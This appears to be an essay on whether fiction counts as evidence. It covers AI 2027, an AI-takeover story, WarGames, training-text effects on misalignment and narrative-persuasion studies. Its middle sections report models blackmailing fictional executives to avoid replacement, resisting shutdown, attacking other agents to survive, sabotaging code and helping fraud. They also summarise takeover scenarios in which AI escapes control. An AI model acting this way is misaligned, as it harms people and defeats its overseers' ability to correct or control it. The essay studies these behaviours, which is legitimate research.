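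Other psychologists have objected that people in such experiments may be interpreting ordinary language sensibly rather than breaking a law of probability. Someone who sees "suspension" beside "invasion and suspension" might take the first to mean suspension without an invasion. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this can't explain the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one of the two statements.

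But a commenter on LessWrong objected that, under that design, the forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a likely cause that the others had not thought of. In that case 0.47 per cent could have been a reasonable estimate and 0.14 per cent too low. The second group would have overlooked a cause, which is a different mistake from judging two events together more probable than one of them alone.

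The objection is fair, but it doesn't cover all of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They also asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The students saw both options together, and 58 per cent wrongly chose the second. The share fell to 29 per cent when the heart attack and the age referred to two different men, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused much of the error. People make this error less often when they think in numbers of cases, so it helps to ask how many of 1,000 men would fit each description.

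A detailed scenario can therefore raise readers' probability estimates for a bad reason or a good one. It may seem likely because it is coherent, or it may draw their attention to a real possibility they had missed.

### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI models to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50 per cent faster than they would without AI help, and by January 2027 about three times as fast. During 2027 the models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. A Chinese rival is only months behind. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI wipes out humanity, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending.

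The project presents the scenario as its best guess, with predictive accuracy as the goal, but also as one of many possible futures. Its five writers drafted one period after another until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They still consider the task impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war. They think it is worth attempting because it makes them notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss.

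The title of *AI 2027* has misled some readers. When the scenario came out, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI (their modal year), but their median dates were later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, and every other year less, considers 2027 the most likely year but still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is wrong.

Most of the argument rests on three claims. AI that can do AI research speeds up the development of better AI. A company can train a model on a list of rules but can't tell whether the model has adopted them or only behaves well when it expects to be checked. And a close rival gives the company a reason not to stop. Changing any of these would change the events. If the Chinese company were five years behind, for example, OpenBrain could afford to pause. The company names and a 10,000-person protest in Washington are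 illustrative details. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on Neom, rewrote the text to make it engaging. The other writers credit him with the fun parts and themselves with the boring parts, which contain most of the argument.

The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) calls the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction" and notes that critics might think such stories are better at spooking people than educating them. Ali Farhadi, who runs the Allen Institute for AI, reviewed the scenario and said he had no objection to forecasts but wasn't impressed by this one. On LessWrong, in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, one participant argued that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known member, had not necessarily abandoned OpenAI's assumptions when he left the company over safety. That is a good reason to look for evidence from outside OpenAI, though it doesn't make the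 assumptions wrong.

The writers themselves make a more useful criticism, which is that their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI in the story starts to speed up AI research, and they think its progress from research engineer to superhuman could be about five times slower or faster than they describe.

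#### How the forecast has done

Because the scenario contains dates and figures, people can score it. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress predicted for the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months and finish in the middle of 2029. This assumes a constant pace, which the scenario does not predict. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, although anyone can check the measurements they used.

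Their forecasts have since moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later update from the AI Futures Project moved the forecasts slightly earlier, and the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, moved them much earlier. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a great deal. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research.

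*AI 2027* may therefore turn out to be close, but this bears mainly on its steps about speed. Test scores and computing power provide little evidence about whether a model trained by OpenBrain's methods would turn against the company. Support for that step has to come from work such as Højmark and colleagues' experiment on reward-seeking in o3. The scenario's detail also has gaps. In its account of 2025 and 2026, models flatter researchers and lie in a few rigged demonstrations, but they do nothing like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

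Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw sweeping controls on AI chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in written steps. That is impressive and some reason to take his later work seriously. The introduction to *AI 2027* mentions that he also got many things wrong, but it lists only his successes, so readers can't work out a success rate from it.

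### The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In the middle of their September 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about a company called Galvanic that trains an AI called Sable. Sable escapes the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a virus that causes cancer. People come to depend on AI for treatments and hand over more and more computing power, until the AI no longer needs them.

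The two authors claim to know only the ending, not the events leading to it, and their claim applies only if somebody builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky usually compares this to chess. A beginner who plays the best chess program can safely predict that it will win, but can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program.

If this is right, the conjunction rule barely weakens their conclusion. A reader may give the cancer virus one chance in a million and still accept the ending, because the virus is only one of many possible methods. For the same reason, the story adds little support for the ending. That support has to come from the book's general claims that training produces goals nobody chose, that an AI with such goals would have no use for people, and that it would be capable enough to win.

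The last claim depends on how much difference skill can make in the real world. Skill lets a strong chess player beat a beginner, but a careful child can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent, however intelligent. Taking over the world plainly leaves more room for skill than noughts and crosses, but an AI would also need factories, laboratories and time, and the chess comparison does not show how far intelligence can make up for lacking them. Marcus objects at roughly this point. He enjoyed the book as science fiction but found its account of the killing unconvincing.

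One sound story would answer the complaint that nobody has shown how extinction could happen, but it would not show how likely an AI is to take the route it describes.

### Reagan and *WarGames*

The best-known case of a story that led people to look for evidence is the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager unknowingly breaks into the computer of NORAD, the American air-defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Kaplan (2016) describes the case in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, using interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library.

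President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The Reagan Library's list of screenings confirms the date. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. Some of the politicians hid smiles or raised their eyebrows. Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

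Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who worked out the answer for Vessey, relied on what he knew about espionage, not on the film. He knew that America's National Security Agency had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he reasoned that other countries could do the same to America. An engineer named Willis Ware had described the weakness of computer networks in a 1967 paper, but few people acted on it. Ware had also advised the screenwriters, who worried that their plot was implausible because the military would surely keep its computers off public telephone lines. He told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends.

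Government papers support the rest of the sequence. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is a draft directive with a covering note. According to the note, a working group first met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after Reagan's question, to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The new draft added computers, which the note describes as a significant change. Reagan signed the final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), on 17 September 1984. It warns that foreign nations extensively use technology to exploit such systems and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. Congress later overrode the directive because it made a spy agency responsible for both private and government computers.

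These papers confirm the dates, but neither mentions the film, so the claim that it prompted the work rests on Kaplan's account. Officials might have revised a 1977 policy even without the film, as computers spread. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* treats the episode as one of the best examples of science fiction influencing policy. Kaplan thinks films rarely influence policy. Reagan had also watched *Octopussy* and *Return of the Jedi* in the previous two weeks, and neither is credited with changing computer security policy.

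### Fictional insight

Reagan got from the film what a 2010 LessWrong post, *fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, calls an insight. In the post's main sense, an insight is a possibility that a person had never considered but should give more than a negligible probability. Evidence, by contrast, changes the probability of a claim the person is already considering. A perfect reasoner would need no insights because it would already have thought of every possibility. People have limited time and imagination, so they can learn from a novel that contains no observations, much as they can learn from a mathematical proof that they could in principle have found themselves.

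The distinction also explains the objection to the Istanbul experiment. A forecaster who reads the Poland scenario gets no new evidence about Poland, but she may realise that she had overlooked a possibility, and can then reasonably correct her estimate.

One commenter replied that serious analysis should do this, because asking "what could happen?" produces more useful answers than asking what would make an entertaining story. The person they were answering agreed that this would be ideal, but had already pointed out that most people would never have encountered certain ideas about the future if they had to wait for serious studies. Ware's 1967 paper, for example, was a serious study that had less effect than a film.

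Insights from fiction can also mislead. Another commenter first felt that George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had given them an amazingly useful new perspective, but later decided that it had made them too paranoid. A new and vivid possibility can seem more probable than it would to someone who had always known about it.

Researchers can learn from writing stories as well as from reading them. Someone who has to say what happens in March and what happens in April will find the places where they don't know how one event leads to the next. A demand for detail can expose an inconsistency in the same way in Christiano's builder and breaker game. Once a step is named, other people can also see which experiment to run.

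### Finding support for each step

A story can therefore raise a question, but the probability of its events should be estimated from the evidence for each step. This means removing the story's surface features, listing the steps that remain, and asking what evidence there is for each one, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The table applies this method to *WarGames*, using what specialists knew in 1983. The percentages are only illustrative.

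| Step | Support | Probability, given earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| A military computer is open to telephone calls | Ware knew that officers left connections open | 90% |
| An outsider finds the number | Hackers had programs that dialled every number in an area | 90% |
| The outsider gets in | American agencies had done similar things to other countries | 80% |
| The intrusion nearly starts a nuclear war | Only the film | 1% |

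The probability of the first three steps together is about 65 per cent, and that of all four is about 0.6 per cent. The estimate for the fourth step is little more than a guess. If its true probability could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the estimate for the whole plot should range from about 0.06 to 6.5 per cent. Other routes to an accidental nuclear war would need separate estimates. Someone who judged the film as a whole might have dismissed the break-in, which Reagan's directive dealt with, along with the war, or come to fear both equally.

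## AI systems that have learned from stories about AI

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including novels and screenplays in which machines turn on people. A story about an AI that deceives its makers can therefore help cause a real AI to do the same, whereas *WarGames* changed what Reagan thought about military computers without changing the computers. This effect on language models complicates the rule that fiction is not evidence.

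In pretraining, developers adjust a neural network until it predicts the next word well across a vast collection of text. The result is a base model, which further training, called post-training, turns into a helpful assistant. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a base model in conversation is best understood as playing a role. Given the start of a dialogue, it produces what the character would probably say next, based on the characters in its training text. One familiar character is the AI that attacks humans to protect itself, so a conversation that sets up this plot can lead the model to continue it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it "would probably choose [its] own".

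### Evidence and causes

A false rumour that a bank is about to fail may cause the bank to fail if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. The rumour is no evidence about the bank's accounts, but someone who knows it is false still has a reason to worry once she learns that many customers have heard it.

The events of *The Terminator* are not evidence about real machines. But if a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar stories, that is a fact about a real system, and it could make the system more likely to behave like the machines in the stories. This applies only to systems trained on such text, and not, for example, to a program that learned chess purely by playing against itself.

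A language model responds to wording, so a name or a dramatic phrase in its instructions might lead it to continue one kind of story instead of another. The name would then be part of the cause of the model's behavior, though a machine's name is normally a surface detail that doesn't affect what the machine does.

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that text about misbehaving AIs makes real ones misbehave. A misaligned AI is one that acts against its developers' intentions. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, set out the idea in a 2025 essay. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as saying it is still "pretty hypothetical".

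An early hint came from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which used a mathematical method to estimate which training passages most influenced a model's answer. When the model was asked whether it consented to being shut down, it produced a refusal that included the claim that it enjoyed living and learning. One of the most influential passages was a scene in which HAL, the computer from *2001*, talks to the crew while one of them keeps his hand near a cut-off switch. The passage's influence was only estimated, since nobody retrained the model without it to see whether the answer changed.

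### Changing the training text

A direct test requires training similar models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The baseline model learned from ordinary web text. For a second model, software removed most documents about AI or about hostile non-human characters such as HAL, about 9 per cent of the pretraining text. The other two models learned from ordinary text plus documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. One model's added documents described AIs misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's described AIs behaving well.

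Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

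| Training text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

On the first set of questions, learning from ordinary text about AI raised the odds of a misaligned choice from 31:69 to 45:55, a factor of about 1.8, or a little under one bit. The true effect may be smaller, because the baseline model, which had learned from this text, was the most likely to choose an option for its position on the page. Each question appeared in both orders, so choosing by position would pull its score up towards 50 per cent.

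When Tice and colleagues spread documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training, the documents made little difference to how often the model chose the misaligned action, and none on questions they did not cover. But when the documents made up half of the last billion tokens of training, the model chose that action more than two-thirds of the time, both on questions the documents covered and on those they did not.

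Some of the effects lasted through post-training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had learned from documents about well-behaved AIs. But the model that had seen extra misbehaviour throughout its training now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. If so, the simplest version of the hypothesis, that more bad examples always produce a worse model, is wrong.

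These results are also weaker evidence about fiction than about text in general. The filter removed news and research about AI as well as stories, and the added documents included research papers, lectures and news articles alongside science fiction. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction alone, for example by rewriting *Huckleberry Finn* to include a kind AI companion, it worked much less well than their main documents. They suggest this is because much of a story's text is scenery and plot, and because their main documents were much closer to the test questions.

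The study is good evidence that text about AI can change how a small model answers questions about AI. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and tested the models on choosing answers, which is easier than carrying out a plan. They also left out the reinforcement learning that large companies now use heavily.

Stories had a clearer effect in *Story Imprinting* (2026), which tested much more capable models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained further on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, somebody insults a helpful adviser, who then slips harmful advice into a friendly reply. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. When none of the stories contained sabotage, the rate after an insult was 0.9 per cent.

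The stories contained no AI characters, so removing films about robots from the training text would not remove every harmful example. The models also learned more from characters who resembled a helpful assistant than from dismissive ones. If this holds for ordinary fiction, the courteous HAL may influence an AI assistant more than the Terminator. However, the stories were written to test one habit at a time, and the models learned from them after pretraining, when a small amount of text can have a large effect.

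### The blackmail experiments

The most disputed case began with Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that the testers placed the model in a fictional company and let it read the company's email, where it learned that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. In June 2025, Anthropic published similar experiments with models from several companies. According to *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, leading models blackmailed a fictional executive in 80 to 96 per cent of trials.

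Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying that the purpose of the experiment was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". That is a reason not to treat 96 per cent as an estimate of how often AI systems blackmail people at work. But the models did write the threats, and researchers still had to explain why.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's own explanation in *Teaching Claude Why*. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, so it treats the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acts as the AI in such a story would.

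They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the base models behind them. All had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail experiments, so none could have learned the scenario from reports about it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on invented stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They then trained it on general conversations and compared it with a model that wasn't trained on the stories. The stories were not about blackmail, but they made the model substantially less likely to misbehave in the tests.

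A larger collection, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. To see how much the stories added, the team trained some models on the documents alone and others on the documents plus about 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In a smaller model, the benefit of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

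News reports made a stronger claim. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic as believing that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported it in similar terms. But Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones, and an improvement from adding good stories doesn't show that the bad ones caused the behaviour.

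Another of their experiments worked at least as well without any stories. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, including the blackmail test, from 22 to about 1 per cent. Training it on thousands of examples of an AI refusing temptations similar to those in the tests reduced the rate only to 15 per cent, though the rate fell further when the examples also explained the AI's reasons. This suggests that the safety training had a gap that several kinds of text can fill. It remains unknown how much of the original behaviour came from novels about evil robots.

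### Three explanations of the blackmail

The model may have continued a familiar plot, pursued a goal from its instructions, or had few other options in the set-up. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different results when researchers change the experiment.

| Explanation | If the plot cues go but the goal and options stay | What else should reduce blackmail |
|---|---|---|
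| It continued a familiar plot | Blackmail falls sharply | Training on different stories |
| It pursued a goal | Blackmail hardly changes | Removing the goal, or making blackmail likely to fail |
| It had few other options | Blackmail hardly changes | Adding a harmless way to meet the goal |

The plot cues are hard to remove without changing the rest of the scenario. The affair makes it feel like a thriller but also makes blackmail possible, so deleting it would stop the blackmail whichever explanation is right. A fair test would replace the affair with something boring that the model could use just as effectively to pressure the executive. The follow-up studies mostly changed other things, so their evidence is indirect.

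Kutasov and colleagues came close to such a test by changing the AI's name. In a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when its instructions called it Claude, and much more often when they gave it another name. A new name doesn't add a goal or remove an option, so neither of those explanations accounts for the difference. The result fits the idea that the model was playing a character from a story, but it could also mean that safety training had taught the model to behave well mainly when it was called Claude.

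Wording also mattered in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), in which two AI agents in a simulated world were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of the trials either way. These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests very few trials, but models may well differ in how much such cues affect them.

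In the usual film plot, the machine acts because it wants to survive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether that motive mattered in the blackmail scenario, using four openly available models that write out their reasoning before they act. From each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail. They had the model continue from each sentence 100 times, and compared the outcomes when the sentence's idea was present with those when it never came back.

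Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone, while removing sentences that laid out a plan had more. This weakens the claim that the models blackmailed people because they wanted to live. It doesn't rule out the possibility that they were continuing a familiar plot, because a model could continue a blackmail plot without writing a villain's speech about survival. The experiment also measured only what the models wrote down, which may leave out some of what influenced them.

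*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* offers evidence for the goal explanation. It told three leading models how likely it was that someone would audit their actions. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and the models increasingly discussed the probability in their reasoning. We would expect this from a system that weighs whether blackmail will work. But mentioning an audit may remind a model of the rules, and a model imitating a character in a thriller might also behave better if the character expected an audit.

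Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue for the third explanation in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare such experiments with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which trainers unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. They note that the blackmail scenario, by the experimenters' own account, closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The experiment showed that models can produce blackmail, but showed little about how often they would do so in a less contrived situation.

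In some shutdown experiments, a model has to choose between finishing its task and obeying an instruction to turn itself off. As a control, researchers could create the same kind of conflict by telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often over desserts, the shutdown experiment's resemblance to a film isn't what causes the wavering.

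Instructions can also matter more than plot. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* tested the scenario on seven smaller models and found blackmail rates from 0 to 28 per cent. Adding three lines that told the model to use all available information, including personal information, sharply raised the rate in one model from its original 18 per cent. The lines didn't change the plot, but they made it easier to read the instructions as permission. Exposure to similar stories can't be the whole explanation, because three of the seven models never blackmailed anyone, even though all seven were presumably trained on internet text full of such stories.

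Some later failures are also less like the usual film about a machine fighting for its life. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models sabotaged code, helped with fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. The goal and the restricted options probably account for much of the blackmail, with the story cues adding to it in some models. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

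### "It is only playing a role"

A common reply to such experiments is that the model was only playing a role. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an accomplished actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, so the performance doesn't predict how the actor will behave offstage.

The comparison is more useful for forecasting than for reassurance. A stage gun is a prop, and everybody knows when the play has ended, but a model with access to a company's real email can send an executive a real threat, whatever led the model to write it. Shanahan and colleagues hold both that there is "no-one at home" in a base model and that its role-playing can do serious harm.

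In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi recounts Evan Hubinger's reply to a critic who considered the blackmail scenario unrealistic. Hubinger said that Anthropic still wouldn't want Claude to blackmail anyone in such a situation. A practical reason to agree with him is that if a model behaves badly whenever its surroundings look like fiction, people can make it misbehave by creating such surroundings.

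Shanahan and colleagues' account was mainly about base models, and they were unsure how well it would fit models after more training. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a newer theory in which post-training makes the helpful assistant a stable, privileged character instead of one temporary role among many. If that is right, it is less reassuring to say that a model is only playing a role, because users meet the same character in nearly every conversation, and a harmful habit in that character could affect all of them.

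The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that it matters whether a model is directly imitating the kind of AI behaviour at stake. If it is, forecasters should expect more trouble in situations that resemble the stories and less in ordinary ones. That could lower the estimate of trouble in most office work, but not to zero, because companies do replace their AI systems and employees do have secrets in their email. The experiments can't show how often these circumstances occur together with a strong goal and no other way to achieve it, because the testers combined them on purpose.

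The remedy also depends on the explanation. If a developer thinks the model is imitating a villain, they can change its training text or give it a steadier character. If the problem is the goal, clearer limits and a real chance of an audit should help more. If the model has too few options, it needs an acceptable way to object, such as a person it can write to. Better stories would not solve every problem. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and that kind of failure is closer to what went wrong in the attack on Hugging Face.

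The results from Tice and colleagues give only weak support for the idea that researchers should publish fewer stories about AI failure because such stories can help cause failures. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices to 9 per cent with the ordinary text about AI still in place, and to 4 per cent with most of it removed, so most of the improvement came without removing anything. Many of the added documents also described the harmful option openly, then showed the AI considering and rejecting it.

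## What studies of the public have found

Psychologists have been testing whether stories change what people believe since at least 1991. Most of these experiments don't involve AI, but they test the idea that people can come to believe part of a story they know is invented, which underlies worries about fictional evidence. Other researchers have asked the public directly about robots and AI.

### False claims in a short story

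In an early experiment, the psychologists Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice gave people a short story called *The Kidnapping*, in which the characters make claims about the real world. Half of these claims are true and half are false, including one that most forms of mental illness are contagious. Readers later took longer to judge a statement if the story had contained a false version of it. The false version apparently interfered with their judgment, though this doesn't show that they believed it.

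Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997), in *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, measured how stories affect readers' beliefs. Some students read a story set at their own university, and others read one set at a different university. Only the story set elsewhere had a significant effect on what they believed. The researchers concluded that readers have to make an effort to disbelieve what a story tells them. On this view, the students made that effort only when they knew the setting.

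Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, ran three exact replications of the experiment. Students again became more willing to accept what the characters had said, even when it was blatantly false, but the difference between the two settings did not reappear.

A reader who wants to know what happens to Brad has little reason to stop and check a remark about mental illness. In a film about a hostile AI, the danger is the plot, so viewers may examine it more critically. The experiments apply better to such a film's background assumptions, such as the idea that an AI becomes dangerous the moment it becomes conscious.

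### Absorption and belief

People who are absorbed in a story may be less inclined to argue with it. Psychologists call this absorption narrative transportation. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced a 15-item questionnaire to measure it. Readers rate, for instance, how easily they could picture the events and how often their minds wandered.

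In Green and Brock's main story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. After reading it, students estimated how often fatal stabbings happen in the United States and how often they happen at malls in Ohio. These questions are relevant to AI failure stories because they test whether a vivid story makes similar events seem more common. The table compares the more absorbed half of readers with the less absorbed half. Higher scores mean readers thought stabbings were more frequent. The last column divides the gap between the two halves by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers varied.

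| Experiment | Students | More absorbed | Less absorbed | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 11.35 | 10.26 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 69 | 11.12 | 10.22 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 274 | 11.56 | 10.78 | 0.31 |

These gaps are fairly small. If you picked one reader at random from each half, the more absorbed reader would have the higher score about 60 per cent of the time.

People who already thought the world was violent might have found the story more absorbing, which would also explain the gaps. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had answered the belief questions five to nine weeks before reading the story. The students' earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became, but their absorption predicted how much they changed their minds about supervising psychiatric patients and about whether the world is just.

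A stronger test is to change how absorbed readers are and see whether their beliefs change too. In the second experiment, Green and Brock told some students to read like an actor preparing to play the victim's sister, and others to look for words too hard for a child of about ten. Those looking for hard words were only slightly less absorbed than the rest, and several said they had got caught up in the story and forgotten to look. In a fourth experiment, 258 students read a story about a starving boy and his dog stranded on the ice. This time the instructions did reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs matched the story less closely as a result.

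Green and Brock also asked students to circle anything in the mall story that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, compared with more than 10 for the less absorbed half.

#### Does it help to know that a story is fiction?

Green and Brock told half their readers that the mall story came from a newspaper and the other half that it came from a fiction magazine. Both groups were equally absorbed, and the label generally made no difference to their beliefs. In each of the first two experiments, about a third of the students could not correctly say afterwards which label they had seen. Among those who could, students given the fiction label thought violence was more common in the first experiment, while in the second, students given the newspaper label agreed more with the story on two other questions.

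This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people treat films as if they were cases from history. But people already know that stabbings happen, so calling this one fiction gave readers little reason to think such a crime unlikely. A fiction label might matter more for a story about something that has never happened.

*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes a 2014 experiment in which Rapp and colleagues placed information in ordinary and fantastic stories, then quizzed readers about the real world. Readers used information from both kinds of story, but less from the fantastic ones. If the same is true of films, a drama set in a present-day office could mislead people about AI more easily than *The Terminator* does.

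### Two weeks later

Most people who remember a film about AI saw it long ago, so it matters whether these effects last. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) changed the setting of *The Kidnapping* to Heidelberg, added a love story and included 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false. Fifty-eight people read this version and 23 read an unrelated story. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale immediately, and the other half about two weeks later.

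People who read a false claim agreed less with the truth than those who read the unrelated story, by 0.34 points immediately and 0.61 points after two weeks. The true claims made no significant difference at either time. Readers of false claims were also less certain of their answers just after reading, but about as certain as anyone else two weeks later.

An effect that grows with time is called a sleeper effect. Appel and Richter propose that readers at first discount a claim because they remember it came from a story, but later forget the source and still remember the claim. Earlier research had found that readers were good at identifying which information came from a story just after reading it, but worse a week later. Appel and Richter did not test this explanation themselves.

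The effect fairly clearly lasted, but it is less clear that it grew. The rise from 0.34 to 0.61 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so on its own it could easily be due to chance. Appel and Richter's significant result concerns the gap between true and false claims, which widened partly because agreement with the true claims also rose a little. Even 0.61 points is a small change on a nine-point scale. Readers agreed slightly less that exercise strengthens the heart, but they did not become convinced that it weakens it.

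If fiction misleads people because they forget the source, famous films may do less harm than their fame suggests, since people who picture a robot uprising usually know where they got the idea. Forgetting the source better explains assumptions that no one connects with a particular film anymore.

### "Killer robots"

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using ideas from films to frighten people. Political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested whether the name makes a difference, and summarised their 2018 paper for the website Good Authority.

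Researchers surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and tested whether attitudes changed when the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked which hit science-fiction films and series from a list people had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons, so that they would have the films and series in mind, and the other half afterwards.

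Neither the campaigners' name for the weapons nor the reminder of science fiction films had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if the film questions came first, but this was true only of the keenest fans. Few people mentioned science fiction when they explained their views in their own words. Young and Carpenter concluded that most opposition came from real concerns about the weapons, not from the campaigners' language.

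That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment could have missed a small effect. If opinion is evenly divided, chance can easily produce a difference of up to about six percentage points between two groups of 500. The films may not explain the result for keen fans, because Young and Carpenter could not randomly assign people to watch many films, and fans may differ from other people in other ways. The researchers did control the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction after a reminder is better evidence that films can affect an answer. But that reaction comes from a small part of the sample, where chance results are more common.

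### Watching science fiction and views of technology

If films taught people to fear AI, those who watch the most science fiction should be the most hostile to it. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and questioned 1,205 of them again about six months later.

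Respondents were first asked what came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half gave a general answer, such as robots or computers. Thirteen per cent described AI as a danger that could get out of hand, and 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Only 35 people, fewer than 2 per cent of the sample, named *The Terminator* or Skynet.

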